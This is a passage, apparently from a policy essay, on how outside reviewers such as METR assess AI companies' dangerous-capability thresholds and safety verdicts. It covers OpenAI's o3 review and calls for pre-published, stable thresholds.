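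The review was narrower than the Index had called for. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR assessed neither the model's overall capabilities nor the decision to release it. METR judged whether OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds were clear, but not whether they were valid. MCNAIR's 2026 review of Anthropic's conclusion about novel chemical and biological weapons went further by examining whether the evidence supported the verdict. In cybersecurity, outsiders have more often run new tests, such as the AI Security Institute's tests on practice networks.

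Access is of limited use if a company hasn't stated what it is trying to show. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which discusses the risk of losing control of AI, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing how to verify and audit companies' safety claims before the companies have made any that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. The problem is less severe for biology and hacking, where tests are more mature. But even a reviewer with every transcript of o3's tests would have needed OpenAI's pass marks to judge the verdict.

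METR would prefer companies to publish thresholds that don't change with each new model. As a compromise, it suggests they update the thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.
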